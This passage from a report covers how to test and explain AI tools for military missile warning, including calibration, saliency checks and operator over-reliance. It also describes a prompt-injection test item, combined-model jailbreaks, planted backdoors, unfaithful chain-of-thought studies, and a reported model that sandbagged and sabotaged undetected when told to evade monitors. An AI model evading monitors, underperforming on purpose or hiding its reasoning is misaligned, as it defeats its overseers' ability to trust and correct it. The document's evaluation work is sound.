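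The study did not test a deployed tool, which would have its own instructions, documents and safeguards. An officer could also question or ignore a real tool's answer, and nobody would ask a tool that only summarises intelligence to choose between a threat and a strike. Jensen and colleagues say that anyone deploying a model should separately test the configuration they use. They collected no answers from human experts, so their results cannot show whether officers would agree with one another more often than the models did. Scale AI, which co-wrote the study, has a commercial interest in the subject because it builds planning agents for the US military (Tadross and Jonker, 2026, *Securing America's Decision Advantage*). The researchers have published their scenarios and the models' answers, so others can check the analysis.

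Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, so good behaviour in an obviously artificial crisis is weaker evidence of how a tool would behave in use. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* compares this to the way some malware stays inactive in a test environment.

These experiments are a good reason to test any advisory tool repeatedly and with varied wording, but they do not provide an error rate for a particular tool. Their findings apply to specific versions of the models, and the Pentagon aims to deploy new commercial models within 30 days, so commanders may already be using a later version by the time a study appears.

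### Why agents weaken ordinary test evidence

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, asked how far existing tests could support promises like the one about Agent Network. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, identified eight assumptions about the system under test that the practices depend on, and concluded that agents weaken all eight.

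| What ordinary tests assume | How an agent weakens the assumption |
|---|---|
| Evaluators can sort possible behaviour into classes and test a sample of each | It combines its tools into new sequences of actions |
| Evaluators know what inputs the system will receive | It picks sources while it runs |
| The connected systems and tools stay the same | The set can grow after approval |
| Repeated trials are independent samples of a stable process | A small early difference affects every later step |
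| Results stay valid until someone changes the system | Its memory changes its behaviour without any new software |
| The goal stays fixed | It reorders its priorities as events develop |
| Parts behave together as they did alone | One agent's free text becomes another's input |
| A human can supervise the system | Speed, opacity and changing behaviour leave less chance to intervene |

In one of their scenarios, which resembles missile warning, an agent maintains a shared picture of the sea around a group of warships, using data from radars, aircraft, submarine sensors and allied reports. It looks for gaps in the picture and queries whichever source seems most likely to fill them. If evaluators test how bad weather affects the agent's accuracy, the agent may also query different sensors in those conditions, so a worse picture could result from the weather, the change of sources or both. The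 agent also judges where the gaps are, so if it misses one, it may never query a source that would have exposed it.

The agent's memory causes problems when the watch changes because it passes on the agent's earlier inferences along with sensor observations, without marking which is which. In a warning centre, an agent might infer at night that a radar was faulty and give its reports less weight from then on. The officer who arrived in the morning would see a consistent picture, with no sign that the radar's reports conflicted with it or that nobody had checked the radar for a fault. The software would still be the approved version, so nothing would prompt a new test. Evaluators could freeze the memory to keep their test results valid, but then the agent could no longer carry information from one watch to the next, which is part of what it is meant to do.

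Richard and colleagues do not think anyone can currently support a broad claim that such a system will behave acceptably, so they propose ten narrower claims.

| Claim | Possible evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is trustworthy in a stated role and setting | Scenarios sampled from declared conditions, as for self-driving cars | War is harder to describe in advance than roads and weather |
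| Evaluators can recognise a bad plan behind a good-looking answer | Reviews of each step | Expert labelling is slow and expensive |
| Software checks high-consequence actions before they happen | Rules enforced whenever the agent uses a tool | A commander's goal is hard to turn into exact rules |
| Evaluators can tell a real change from random variation | Repeated runs from the same starting state | Averages can hide severe local instability |
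| They can find the cause of a change | Logs, replays and altered memories | Few systems record where each memory came from |
| Corrections reach everything that relied on an error | Tracing what depended on it | The error may do damage first |
| Confidence in the parts carries over to the whole | Tests of the assembled system | There are too many possible arrangements |
| Evaluators can test messages between agents | Deliberately altered messages | No fixed specification exists |
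| They can trace a failure to its origin | Planted faults | Checks may miss well-formed but false content |
| They can detect unexpected group behaviour | Continuous monitoring | Nobody has validated the alarm thresholds |

They consider claims of the first four kinds recoverable if the methods mature. For a nuclear warning tool, the check on actions looks the most useful because it does not depend on the model's judgement. Separate software could stop an agent from redirecting a sensor without an officer's approval, whatever reason the agent gave, but it could not stop the agent from writing a misleading summary.

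Claims about groups of agents are much harder to support. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which two models each complied with harmful requests less than 3% of the time when attacked alone, but an attacker who combined them succeeded 43% of the time. They also cite an analysis of ten recent designs for coordinating agents. Seven had effects smaller than the ordinary variation between runs, so a developer could easily mistake a lucky run for an improvement.

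Using language models to grade other models' work would save time, but these judges are unreliable. In the first benchmark of such judges to use expert labels, none did well on every type of task. Their verdicts can also change when someone rewords the grading instructions without changing the meaning. In another experiment, altering an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues would use these judges to explore and sort results but not to certify a system.

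The study has important limits. It relied on public documents, mostly American, British and NATO ones, so classified programmes may already do better. It inferred the weaknesses from how agents work and what the testing methods assume, without testing any agents. Many of the proposed remedies come from preliminary papers, and nobody has validated them in military command. The study also did not assess human supervision, which would require experiments with people, so it offers no evidence on whether commanders could catch an agent's mistakes, even though the promise of human authority over Agent Network depends on their ability to do so.

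### A workable test protocol

A program office can still test a writing tool methodically. For a language model that summarises intelligence for warning officers, for example, evaluators could prepare 60 fixed scenarios, each with a packet of reports like those the officers would receive. Before anyone sees an output, experts would list the facts every good summary of a packet must contain. The evaluators would then make six versions of each scenario.

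| Version | Change | What a good summary does |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | Includes every listed fact and does not claim that data are missing |
| Reworded | Same request in other words | Gives the same facts with the same confidence |
| Reordered | Same reports in another order | Does the same |
| Incomplete | No radar report | States that radar data are missing |
| Conflicting | Satellite and radar reports disagree | Describes the disagreement |
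| Tampered | One report contains a hidden instruction to the model | Does not follow the instruction |

Evaluators need the original version as a control for the incomplete one. A model that wrote "some data may be missing" in every summary would pass the incomplete version every time, but officers would soon learn to ignore the phrase. Evaluators should remove different reports in different scenarios so the developer cannot train the model to look for one particular gap.

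With ten runs of each version, the test would produce 3,600 summaries. If two experts each spent ten minutes on every summary, marking would take 1,200 hours, or about five weeks for a team of six. The experts should mark independently, without knowing which version they are reading. They would record false statements, statements the reports don't support, missing facts and confidence that the evidence doesn't justify. The evaluators need to agree beforehand on how to grade the seriousness of errors, because an invented missile launch should count for far more than a wrong date.

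Experts will disagree too. Jensen and colleagues had two experts match 40 free-form proposals to the original options. At least one expert linked the proposal to the model's usual answer in 28 cases, but both did so in only 20. Evaluators should report how often the experts disagree and have a third expert settle serious cases.

To test a tool that drafts options, assessors could judge whether each option is lawful, feasible and consistent with the commander's instructions, without having to agree on the best one. Officers should also write options for the same scenarios. If their answers vary as much as the model's, variation alone is a weak reason to reject the tool.

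Ten runs are too few to rule out occasional errors. If a model makes a serious error in 10% of runs, evaluators who test it ten times will miss the error about 35% of the time. They need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, so they should repeat the most dangerous scenarios more times.

The evaluators should report the average error rate, the rate in the worst scenario and the share of scenarios in which the runs disagree, because models with the same average can differ in how their errors are distributed. Suppose two models each make 10 serious errors in 600 summaries of the original packets. One model's errors are random and fall in about nine different scenarios, while the other gets a single scenario wrong all ten times. Officers might catch the first model's errors by asking again and comparing the answers. Asking the second model again about the scenario it gets wrong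 would only make them more confident in a wrong summary.

Repeating each scenario more times cannot make up for testing too few scenarios. Even if all 3,600 summaries were free of serious errors, they would cover only 60 scenarios. By the 3/n rule, evaluators could then claim only that fewer than 1 in 20 scenarios of this kind would reliably produce a serious error. Even that claim would require the 60 to be a fair sample, so the Federation of American Scientists' advice to use data that resembles the real setting is as important as the number of runs.

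An agent needs further tests. Evaluators should start every run with the same memory and record each source the agent queries and each action it takes. Experts can then grade the agent's steps as well as its final text, and count a failure to check the radar as an error even when the conclusion was right. During silent running, evaluators could keep a copy of the agent from the day it was approved and give both versions the same new reports every week. If the two versions' summaries began to differ more than repeated runs of the approved copy differ from each other, the likely cause would be the agent's accumulated memory, and evaluators could clear parts of it to find the entries responsible.

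## What an explanation must do, and how to test it

Even a tool that passes all its tests will sometimes be wrong, and an officer can't tell from the test results which alerts are mistakes. An explanation might help if it is faithful, meaning it describes what actually produced the output. A plausible story added afterwards could make a mistake more convincing.

### Who needs an explanation, and how soon

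DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, the programme's first manager, Gunning (2017), lists questions that users would want answered, including "Why not something else?" and "When do you fail?" In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, his successor, Turek, writes that developers use explanations to improve a system, service members use them to make decisions, and regulators use them to check that decisions follow the rules.

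The table presents the needs of four people as testable requirements for a warning tool. The times for the first two come from Blair's reconstruction of a launch decision. The pass marks are examples.

| Person | Time available | What they need to know | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning officer | About three minutes | Which sensor raised the alert, how sure the tool is, what else the object could be | In 95 of 100 rehearsed alerts, the officer answers all three questions correctly within 20 seconds |
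| Commander or president | A one-minute briefing, then about seven minutes | What is known, disputed and missing | In 60 test briefings, the tool's summary never omits a sensor conflict or a gap that evaluators planted |
| Certifier | Months | How the model works in general | The certifier correctly predicts the tool's answer in 180 of 200 new cases |
| Investigator | Days or weeks | What happened | Rerunning the stored version on the stored inputs gives the same output and display |

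Almost any tool would meet a requirement that it "shall be explainable to its operators." The certifier's 200 cases should include many that the tool gets wrong. Otherwise, someone who knew the right answers could predict most of the tool's answers without understanding the tool.

The certifier and the investigator matter more here than in most fields because few other people can examine a nuclear system. At an event reported by Carnegie Mellon University, legal scholar Ashley Deeks discussed the "double black box" that forms when officials work in secret with AI tools they may not fully understand. She expected unlawful government actions in classified settings to become even harder to identify.

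### A model simple enough to read

Suppose a satellite detects a bright, moving heat source shortly after dawn, and the tool classifies it as a missile with 88% confidence. Ground radars cannot confirm this for several minutes. The main alternative is sunlight reflecting off high cloud, the usual explanation for the Soviet false alarm of 1983.

The tool could be an inherently interpretable model, which people can read directly. One kind is a scoring system, which adds up a few whole-number points. This one is invented:

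| Evidence | Points |
|---|---|
| The source is climbing | +2 |
| It has burned for more than 60 seconds | +1 |
| A second satellite also detects it | +1 |
| It lies where sunlight could reflect off cloud | −1 |
| **Total for this alert** | **3** |

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives a scoring system for predicting re-arrest in which three points mean an 88% risk, two mean 73% and one means 50%. If a warning system converted points to confidence in the same way, an officer could see which points produced a confidence of 88%. If one of those points came from a second satellite's detection that turned out to be a fault, the score would fall to two and the confidence to 73%. This explanation is faithful because the model uses only the points to calculate its confidence.

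A computer can still learn such a model from data. In the general approach Rudin describes, it looks for the model with the smallest value of:

share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model

Here size means the number of terms or rules. If λ is 0.01, the computer adds a rule only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. That setting would be far too coarse for a warning tool. A rule that prevented false alarms from falling rocket bodies might affect only 1 event in 100,000, so the computer would leave it out. Developers would have to give rare, serious errors much more weight.

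### Attribution, worked through

If the tool is a neural network, developers can use feature attribution, which attributes a share of the output to each input. Examples include saliency maps and the other input-ranking methods in the Pentagon's guidebook.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, define two common methods. The gradient measures how much the score S would change if an input x changed slightly, written ∂S/∂x. Integrated gradients start from a baseline x̄, which represents the absence of the feature, and add up the effect of moving gradually from there to the actual input:

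attribution = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ [∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄)) / ∂x] dα

Suppose the network has learned to calculate its missile score by adding the brightness, capped at 3, to half the speed. The heat source has a brightness of 5 and a speed of 4, in arbitrary units, so its score is 3 + 2 = 5.

| Method | Brightness | Speed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0.5 | – |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 2 | 2 |
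| Integrated gradients, baseline of zero | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline brightness of 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The gradient gives brightness no influence because the source is already past the maximum, so making it slightly brighter would not change the score. But removing brightness entirely would lower the score from 5 to 2. Integrated gradients capture this drop because they cover the whole range from 0 to 5. In the last row, the baseline is an ordinary bright cloud instead of darkness, and brightness receives only a third as much credit.

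All four rows are correct answers to slightly different questions. An officer with three minutes cannot work out which question the display answers, so the contract has to specify the method and the baseline in advance.

For an image, attribution produces a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that influenced the output. Rudin objects that the map shows which parts of the image the network uses but not how it uses them. In her example, a picture of a dog produces nearly the same map for "Siberian husky" as for "flute". A map of the heat source might likewise look the same for "missile" and "reflection". Evaluators should ask for both maps, because maps that look identical give the officer no reason to prefer either answer.

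### Other ways to explain the alert

The tool could show the officer similar past cases, such as the five closest recordings, four of launches and one of a reflection. An officer can take this in quickly. Turek describes a project by Rutgers University and GE Healthcare that chose example images to teach radiologists why an algorithm had diagnosed a collapsed lung. The radiologists could then predict the algorithm's answer better than the condition itself, which is the kind of understanding a certifier needs. However, software can always find a nearest case, even when nothing in its library is close, so the display needs a way to indicate that there is no good match.

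A counterfactual describes a change that would have produced a different answer, such as "if the source had not been climbing, the tool would have reported a reflection". In a scoring system, finding one takes simple subtraction. It is harder for a network that reads pixels, because someone has to decide which pixels would differ if the source were not climbing. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, warn that such mismatches between concepts and pixels have produced misleading conclusions. Usually many changes would reverse the answer, and it is unclear which to show. Druce and colleagues borrow a philosopher's example in which flowers die because neither the gardener nor the Queen of England watered them. People immediately blame the gardener, but getting software to choose the relevant cause remains a research problem. Warning officers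 could avoid some of this difficulty by choosing a short list of counterfactuals before the tool enters service.

Data provenance is a record of where each piece of information came from, when, and what software processed it. It shows which sensor raised the alert, which is the officer's first question, but it does not explain the tool's judgement. Provenance might also have helped in November 1979, when simulated data entered NORAD's live display, if each record had carried a permanent label. Evaluators can test this by feeding in labelled data at the sensor end and checking that the label reaches the screen.

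Researchers can also inspect a network's internal representations, the numbers that its middle layers calculate. They could record these numbers for known launches and known reflections, then train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. If the probe succeeds, the numbers contain information that distinguishes launches from reflections, but the network may not use that information. To find out, the researchers would alter the numbers the probe relied on and see whether the network's answer changed. This method suits a certifier who has months for the work and access to the network's weights, which many makers of commercial models don't give customers.

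A language model could write out its reasoning, stating that a reflection is unlikely because the source is climbing and a second satellite has detected it. This kind of explanation is one of the hardest to verify, although it is the easiest to read.

### What 88% confidence should mean

A tool is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the objects that it calls missiles with 80% confidence, about 80% should be missiles. Suppose evaluators run the tool on 1,000 recorded objects:

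| Stated confidence | Objects | Actual missiles | Actual share | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 120 | 60% | 56% |
| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% | 69% |
| 95% | 500 | 425 | 85% | 85% |

The tool is overconfident by ten points in each of its two highest groups. The average gap, weighted by the number of objects, is eight points. Developers can often reduce such a gap without retraining the network. They turn each confidence into odds, take the natural logarithm, divide it by a fixed number and convert back. A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, and the logarithm of 19 is 2.94. Dividing by 1.7 gives 1.73, which converts back to 85%. The same correction reduces the average gap to about one point, although it slightly widens the gap in the 60% group. Developers have to choose the divisor using one set of recordings, and evaluators have to check it on another.

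Calibration also depends on the base rate. About three-quarters of the objects in this test were missiles. If only 1 in 100 were missiles in operation, and each kind of object looked as it did in the test, a corrected confidence of 85% should be about 2%. A confidence figure is therefore close to meaningless unless the tool's makers state the mix of events it assumes. A suitable requirement would limit the average gap between confidence and accuracy to two percentage points on a sealed set of recordings with the expected mix, and set a second limit for a mix that represents a crisis.

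Because there are no real nuclear attacks on record, evaluators can check a tool's calibration only on whether a detected object is a missile. They cannot use the tool's record to check a displayed probability of attack, such as "attack: 88%".

### Three tests of faithfulness

Evaluators can start by altering the input that the explanation cites. In the worked example, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero attribute 3 points to brightness. Removing the brightness lowers the score by exactly 3, so the explanation passes. On a real network, evaluators could require that replacing the most heavily cited input changes the score more than replacing a randomly chosen one in at least 95 of 100 alerts. They should take the replacement values from recorded events, because a missile with no brightness is unlike anything in the network's training data and may produce a strange score. They should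 also replace inputs in pairs, because if two satellites both detect the source, removing either one alone might not change the score even though the network relies on them.

A harsher test is to damage the model and check whether the explanation changes. Adebayo and colleagues took trained image networks and replaced the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer. An explanation that depends on what the network has learned should then change completely. Explanations from the plain gradient and a method called GradCAM did change, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced almost the same pictures from a randomized network as from a trained one. Those pictures resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes and involves no learning.

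The researchers also trained networks on shuffled labels, so that the networks could only memorise the answers and did no better than guessing on new images. Maps from integrated gradients still showed the outline of the object, and the researchers thought an analyst could easily mistake them for legitimate explanations. The problem was visible only in the signs of the attributions, which had changed. A neat outline around a missile plume would be equally weak evidence that the tool had recognised a missile.

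*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the damage test's results depend on the task. On specially built tasks, Guided Backpropagation passed, as did the plain gradient. Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a newer image model, whose maps changed greatly, as they should. A program office should run the test on its own sensor data rather than rely on results from photographs of birds. Passing shows only that the explanation depends on the model. The plain gradient passes, but it gave brightness no credit in the worked example.

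Evaluators come closest to testing whether an explanation is right when they train a model to rely on a known feature and check whether the explanation identifies it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* used pictures of two objects, only one of which determined the label, so a correct map had to highlight that object. For a warning tool, evaluators could train a copy on recordings in which every launch has a faint mark in one corner. If they confirm that the copy relies on the mark, any explanation that points to the exhaust plume instead fails the test.

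Such shortcuts also arise by accident. Rudin cites a medical network that learned to use the word "portable" on X-ray images, a word that described the machine and not the patient. An adversary might plant a shortcut deliberately. Turek reports that a person using one of DARPA's explanation tools was better at detecting planted backdoors than the automated detection systems available in September 2020. The work also showed that an attacker can activate a backdoor without the exact trigger, so someone other than the original saboteur could exploit it.

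### When a language model explains itself

Researchers have also tested language models by planting a known cause. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern and instead gave other reasons, some of them quite persuasive.

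"Reasoning" models write a long chain of thought before they answer, but it can leave out what influenced the answer. In 2025 Anthropic researchers added hints to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. Both models are now old, so these figures do not describe current ones.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports, however, that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. In some tests where OpenAI told it to evade its monitors, Astra deliberately underperformed without being detected and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. Gizmodo quotes the model's safety documentation as describing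 a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models.

OpenAI notes that most of these results come from tests that instructed the model to hide, and it found no sign of secret messages inside ordinary-looking text. It also found Astra less likely overall than its predecessor to break safety and security restrictions. The results show that a chain of thought can leave out what an overseer most needs to know, but not that Astra routinely conceals its reasons. OpenAI itself concludes that auditors need methods that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

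AI models' reasoning could become still harder to read. Astra uses a design called a looped Transformer, which passes information through the same layers more than once. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than that competitors would extend the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning steps. A warning tool built on a commercial model could then lose much of its readable reasoning in a routine upgrade.

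A program office should therefore treat written reasoning as a list of claims to check. The tool could attach the original sensor report to each factual statement, and evaluators could count how many reports support the statements they are attached to. Evaluators should also add information that has no bearing on the facts, such as a note that the commander already suspects an attack. If the note changes the assessment but the reasoning does not mention it, the tool has failed the test.

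### What DARPA's programme found

Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that DARPA wanted AI systems that end users could understand and "appropriately" trust. DARPA's research teams tested explanations on about 12,700 people. According to Turek, the participants preferred systems that explained their decisions, and explanations helped most when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual. Explanations improved performance only on tasks hard enough for people to need them, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. About 10,800 of the participants took part unsupervised, many presumably online, so the findings may not apply to trained officers in a crisis.

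Druce and colleagues, who took part in the programme, had a result that matters more for certifiers, because failed explanations led them to a flaw in the agent itself. They had trained it to play the video game Amidar, and it played well, apparently dodging enemies at the last moment. They wanted explanations such as "it turned west to avoid the enemy", but their software couldn't produce any that made sense. After much debugging, they suspected the agent and tested it by removing enemies or marking parts of the board as already visited. Its score collapsed. The agent had memorised good moves for familiar situations and had no general rule for avoiding enemies that the software could describe. A missile classifier could similarly score well on recordings that resemble its training data, and a failure to produce consistent counterfactuals would be an early sign of trouble.

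The team later moved to StarCraft II, a complex strategy game, and judged real-time explanations impossible, so players reviewed the agent's decisions after each session instead. In the final study, these reviews improved players' understanding of the agent and their results with it, and the team found no significant improvement without them. Warning officers could use similar reviews in training to learn how a tool behaves, and would then need less explanation during an alert.

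Many claims about explainability have never been tested with people. MIT Lincoln Laboratory reviewed 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found that only 126, or 0.7%, had validated their methods with people. That percentage seems a little unfair because the total includes papers that made no claim about human users, but about half of the papers that did make such a claim had not tested it.

Tests of whether explanations lead officers to better decisions have to include the officers and the tool together. Asking people whether they like an explanation is a poor substitute. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) describes an experiment in which people whose only task was to evaluate explanations preferred and trusted the kind that took less thought. People doing the actual task could complete it without engaging with the explanations. A vendor's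 survey showing that officers were satisfied with a tool's explanations would therefore be weak evidence that the explanations improve decisions.

### Whether a warning tool needs explaining at all

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should not rely on black boxes, models too complicated or secret for people to understand. In her view, separate explanations are a poor remedy because they cannot match the model perfectly. If explanations are right 90% of the time, users cannot tell which 10% are wrong. At that rate, about eight of NORAD's 78 possible-threat conferences in 1979 would have involved a wrong explanation.

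She also rejects the common belief that simple models are less accurate. On data from one Florida county, a three-rule model predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial product that uses more than 130 factors. In her work predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the interpretable ones helped the team find errors in the data. She suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) predicts that such a rule would rarely, if ever, allow black boxes in those decisions.

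For a nuclear warning tool, Rudin's argument works best at the fusion stage, where the inputs are already meaningful quantities such as speed, altitude and whether the radar has detected anything. An officer can read a four-line score in seconds and add something the tool doesn't know, such as news of a scheduled Soviet-style training launch, because the score shows whether the tool has already counted it. The argument is weaker for raw infrared images. Rudin thinks developers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, but interpretability is much harder to define for images. One compromise is to let a neural network measure the object and let a readable model assess the measurements, although the score would inherit any measurement errors.

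Rudin's rule is also hard to apply to rare events. Showing that a simple model is as accurate as a neural network at an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would take tens of thousands of events for each model. Her weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. This is more practical, and a program office could put it in a contract now.

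One of her replies does not apply to missile warning. Critics say that people can game a transparent model, and she answers that a well-designed score should reward real improvement, as a credit score should. But an adversary who learned the rules of a missile score would try to lower the score without changing the missile. The rules would have to be secret from outsiders but readable to officers, which classification already allows.

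Others hold that tested performance matters more than explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it worked, because they could see that it helped patients. This view is appealing when time is short, since an officer can read a bare number at once. A more accurate black box might also avoid false alarms that a readable model would raise. But doctors had evidence from millions of patients, and a warning tool has no comparable record in crises, when an officer would most have to rely on it.

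A third view is that people need only evidence they can check. The model can stay opaque as long as the officer can see the sensor data behind the alert and the certifier can see calibration results, formal proofs and planted-cause tests. The false alarms of June 1980 support this view, because officers could reject them by checking other data, without knowing that a chip had failed.

This approach depends on having something independent to check. In the first few minutes of the invented alert, the radars have no view of the source, so the officer has only the two satellites, and sunlight on the same cloud might cause false detections by both. The tool can then at best show that radar confirmation is not yet possible and when it should arrive. It should also let the officer open each satellite's data directly. If that takes longer than the three minutes before the first report, only the investigator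 can check the evidence.

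## Testing operators and tool together

An explanation or a direct sensor feed helps only if officers use it well, and tests of the software alone cannot show whether they will. Officers may follow the tool when it is wrong or overrule it when it is right, so even a very accurate tool could lead to worse decisions. Evaluators therefore need to test the duty crew and the tool as a single system.

People have died from both kinds of mistake in conventional operations. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to faults in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. The crew of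 the cruiser USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake in 1988, when they shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress.

The Patriot cases show that evaluators have to test procedures too. If the rules require a crew to leave the system on automatic, retraining the crew won't solve the problem. Because the cases had several causes, they can't show how much misplaced trust contributed.

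### Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means following the tool when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. The tendencies behind them are called automation bias and algorithm aversion. To measure both, evaluators record an officer's judgement before showing the tool's answer, then record the final judgement:

- **Over-reliance rate:** of the cases where the officer was right at first and the tool was wrong, the share in which the officer switched to the tool's answer.
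- **Under-reliance rate:** of the cases where the officer was wrong at first and the tool was right, the share in which the officer kept the wrong answer.

Suppose an officer alone judges 800 of 1,000 rehearsed events correctly, the tool judges 900 correctly, and their errors are unrelated. Both are right on 720 events, only the tool on 180, only the officer on 80, and neither on 20. If O is the over-reliance rate and U the under-reliance rate, then:

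correct final judgements = 720 + 180 × (1 − U) + 80 × (1 − O)

| How the officer uses the tool | O | U | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always knows which of them is right | 0% | 0% | 980 |
| Always follows the tool | 100% | 0% | 900 |
| Chooses wrongly in half of the disagreements | 50% | 50% | 850 |
| Ignores the tool | 0% | 100% | 800 |
| Chooses wrongly in most disagreements | 75% | 80% | 776 |

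In the last row, the officer does worse with the tool than without it, even though the tool is right more often than the officer. Evaluators of a warning tool should calculate these rates separately for attacks and harmless events, because a single total would not show which kind of error was more common.

Officers can also make errors of omission, failing to act because the tool raised no alert. In classic automation bias, as War on the Rocks (2026) describes it, a commander can see several plausible targets but gives too much weight to the one the system recommends. But an officer cannot consider a missile that never appeared on the display, so a test has to include attacks that the tool misses.

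### Experiments on military advice

Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

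People with little background in AI had a predicted 20% chance of switching answers after AI advice. The chance was 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident. But switching was sometimes the right choice, so these figures do not measure over-reliance directly.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared their results with those of 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI's advice was wrong and the picture was clear enough to check, the cadets had a predicted 8.3% chance of following it, compared with 18.2% for the public. However, the cadets had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice rounds, while the public had identified 52%, about what guessing would achieve, and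 so had more reason to take advice. The researchers adjusted for practice scores but could not tell whether the cadets' training caused the difference.

The researchers also report algorithm aversion in 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the public's. These figures probably overstate the problem, because they seem to include people who already agreed with the correct advice and kept their answer. The researchers count 516 trials for the cadets, which is close to the total number of rounds with AI advice. That total should be about 524, since 236 cadets each had five easier rounds and four of the nine conditions included AI advice.

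*Black Box Warfare* (2026) describes a larger study in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting tool in two experiments. The participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage (Schneier on Security, *AI for Military Support*, 2026). In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) writes that he and two colleagues found no automation bias. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers, but this gap disappeared when they received more detailed information. Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

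Its results may not carry over to missile warning, because rejecting a recommended strike is usually the cautious choice, while rejecting a missile alarm could mean missing an attack. Also, if operators become more willing to approve the tool's recommendations, that is an improvement only if the recommendations are right.

Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 and reported the results in *AI, trust, and the war room*. The officers trusted AI more when it served non-lethal purposes, left some control to humans and was subject to international oversight. These answers help explain which tools officers would accept, but an officer who says they distrust AI may still follow it under pressure.

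An experiment has to include cases hard enough that operators might need the tool. In the 2024 study *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues had people decide whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without AI labels on the objects. In simple scenes, where participants were confident in what they saw, the labels made no significant difference. A crew test with only easy events might likewise make a tool look harmless only because the crew didn't need it.

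### Do people and AI do better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. This loss was slightly larger when the task was to choose between set options, as a warning officer does.

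Two tasks from one of the experiments show how the result can depend on people's own skill:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This is a problem for missile warning, because a program office would most want a tool for the judgements officers find difficult, which may also be where officers are worst at noticing its mistakes.

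Neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference in the 2024 analysis. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to analyse 420 newer papers on generative AI. People with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53, and fell short of whichever was better, people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. But this time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. The researchers call this finding exploratory because experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways. They also made only small checks of the agents' work.

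Neither analysis shows whether explanations reduce over-reliance. An explanation could raise average performance by persuading people to accept more good advice, even if it also led them to accept more bad advice. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti as evidence that explanations can increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. In DARPA's programme, however, explanations helped most when the AI was wrong. A test has to include wrong advice, with and without the explanation, to find out which happens with a particular tool.

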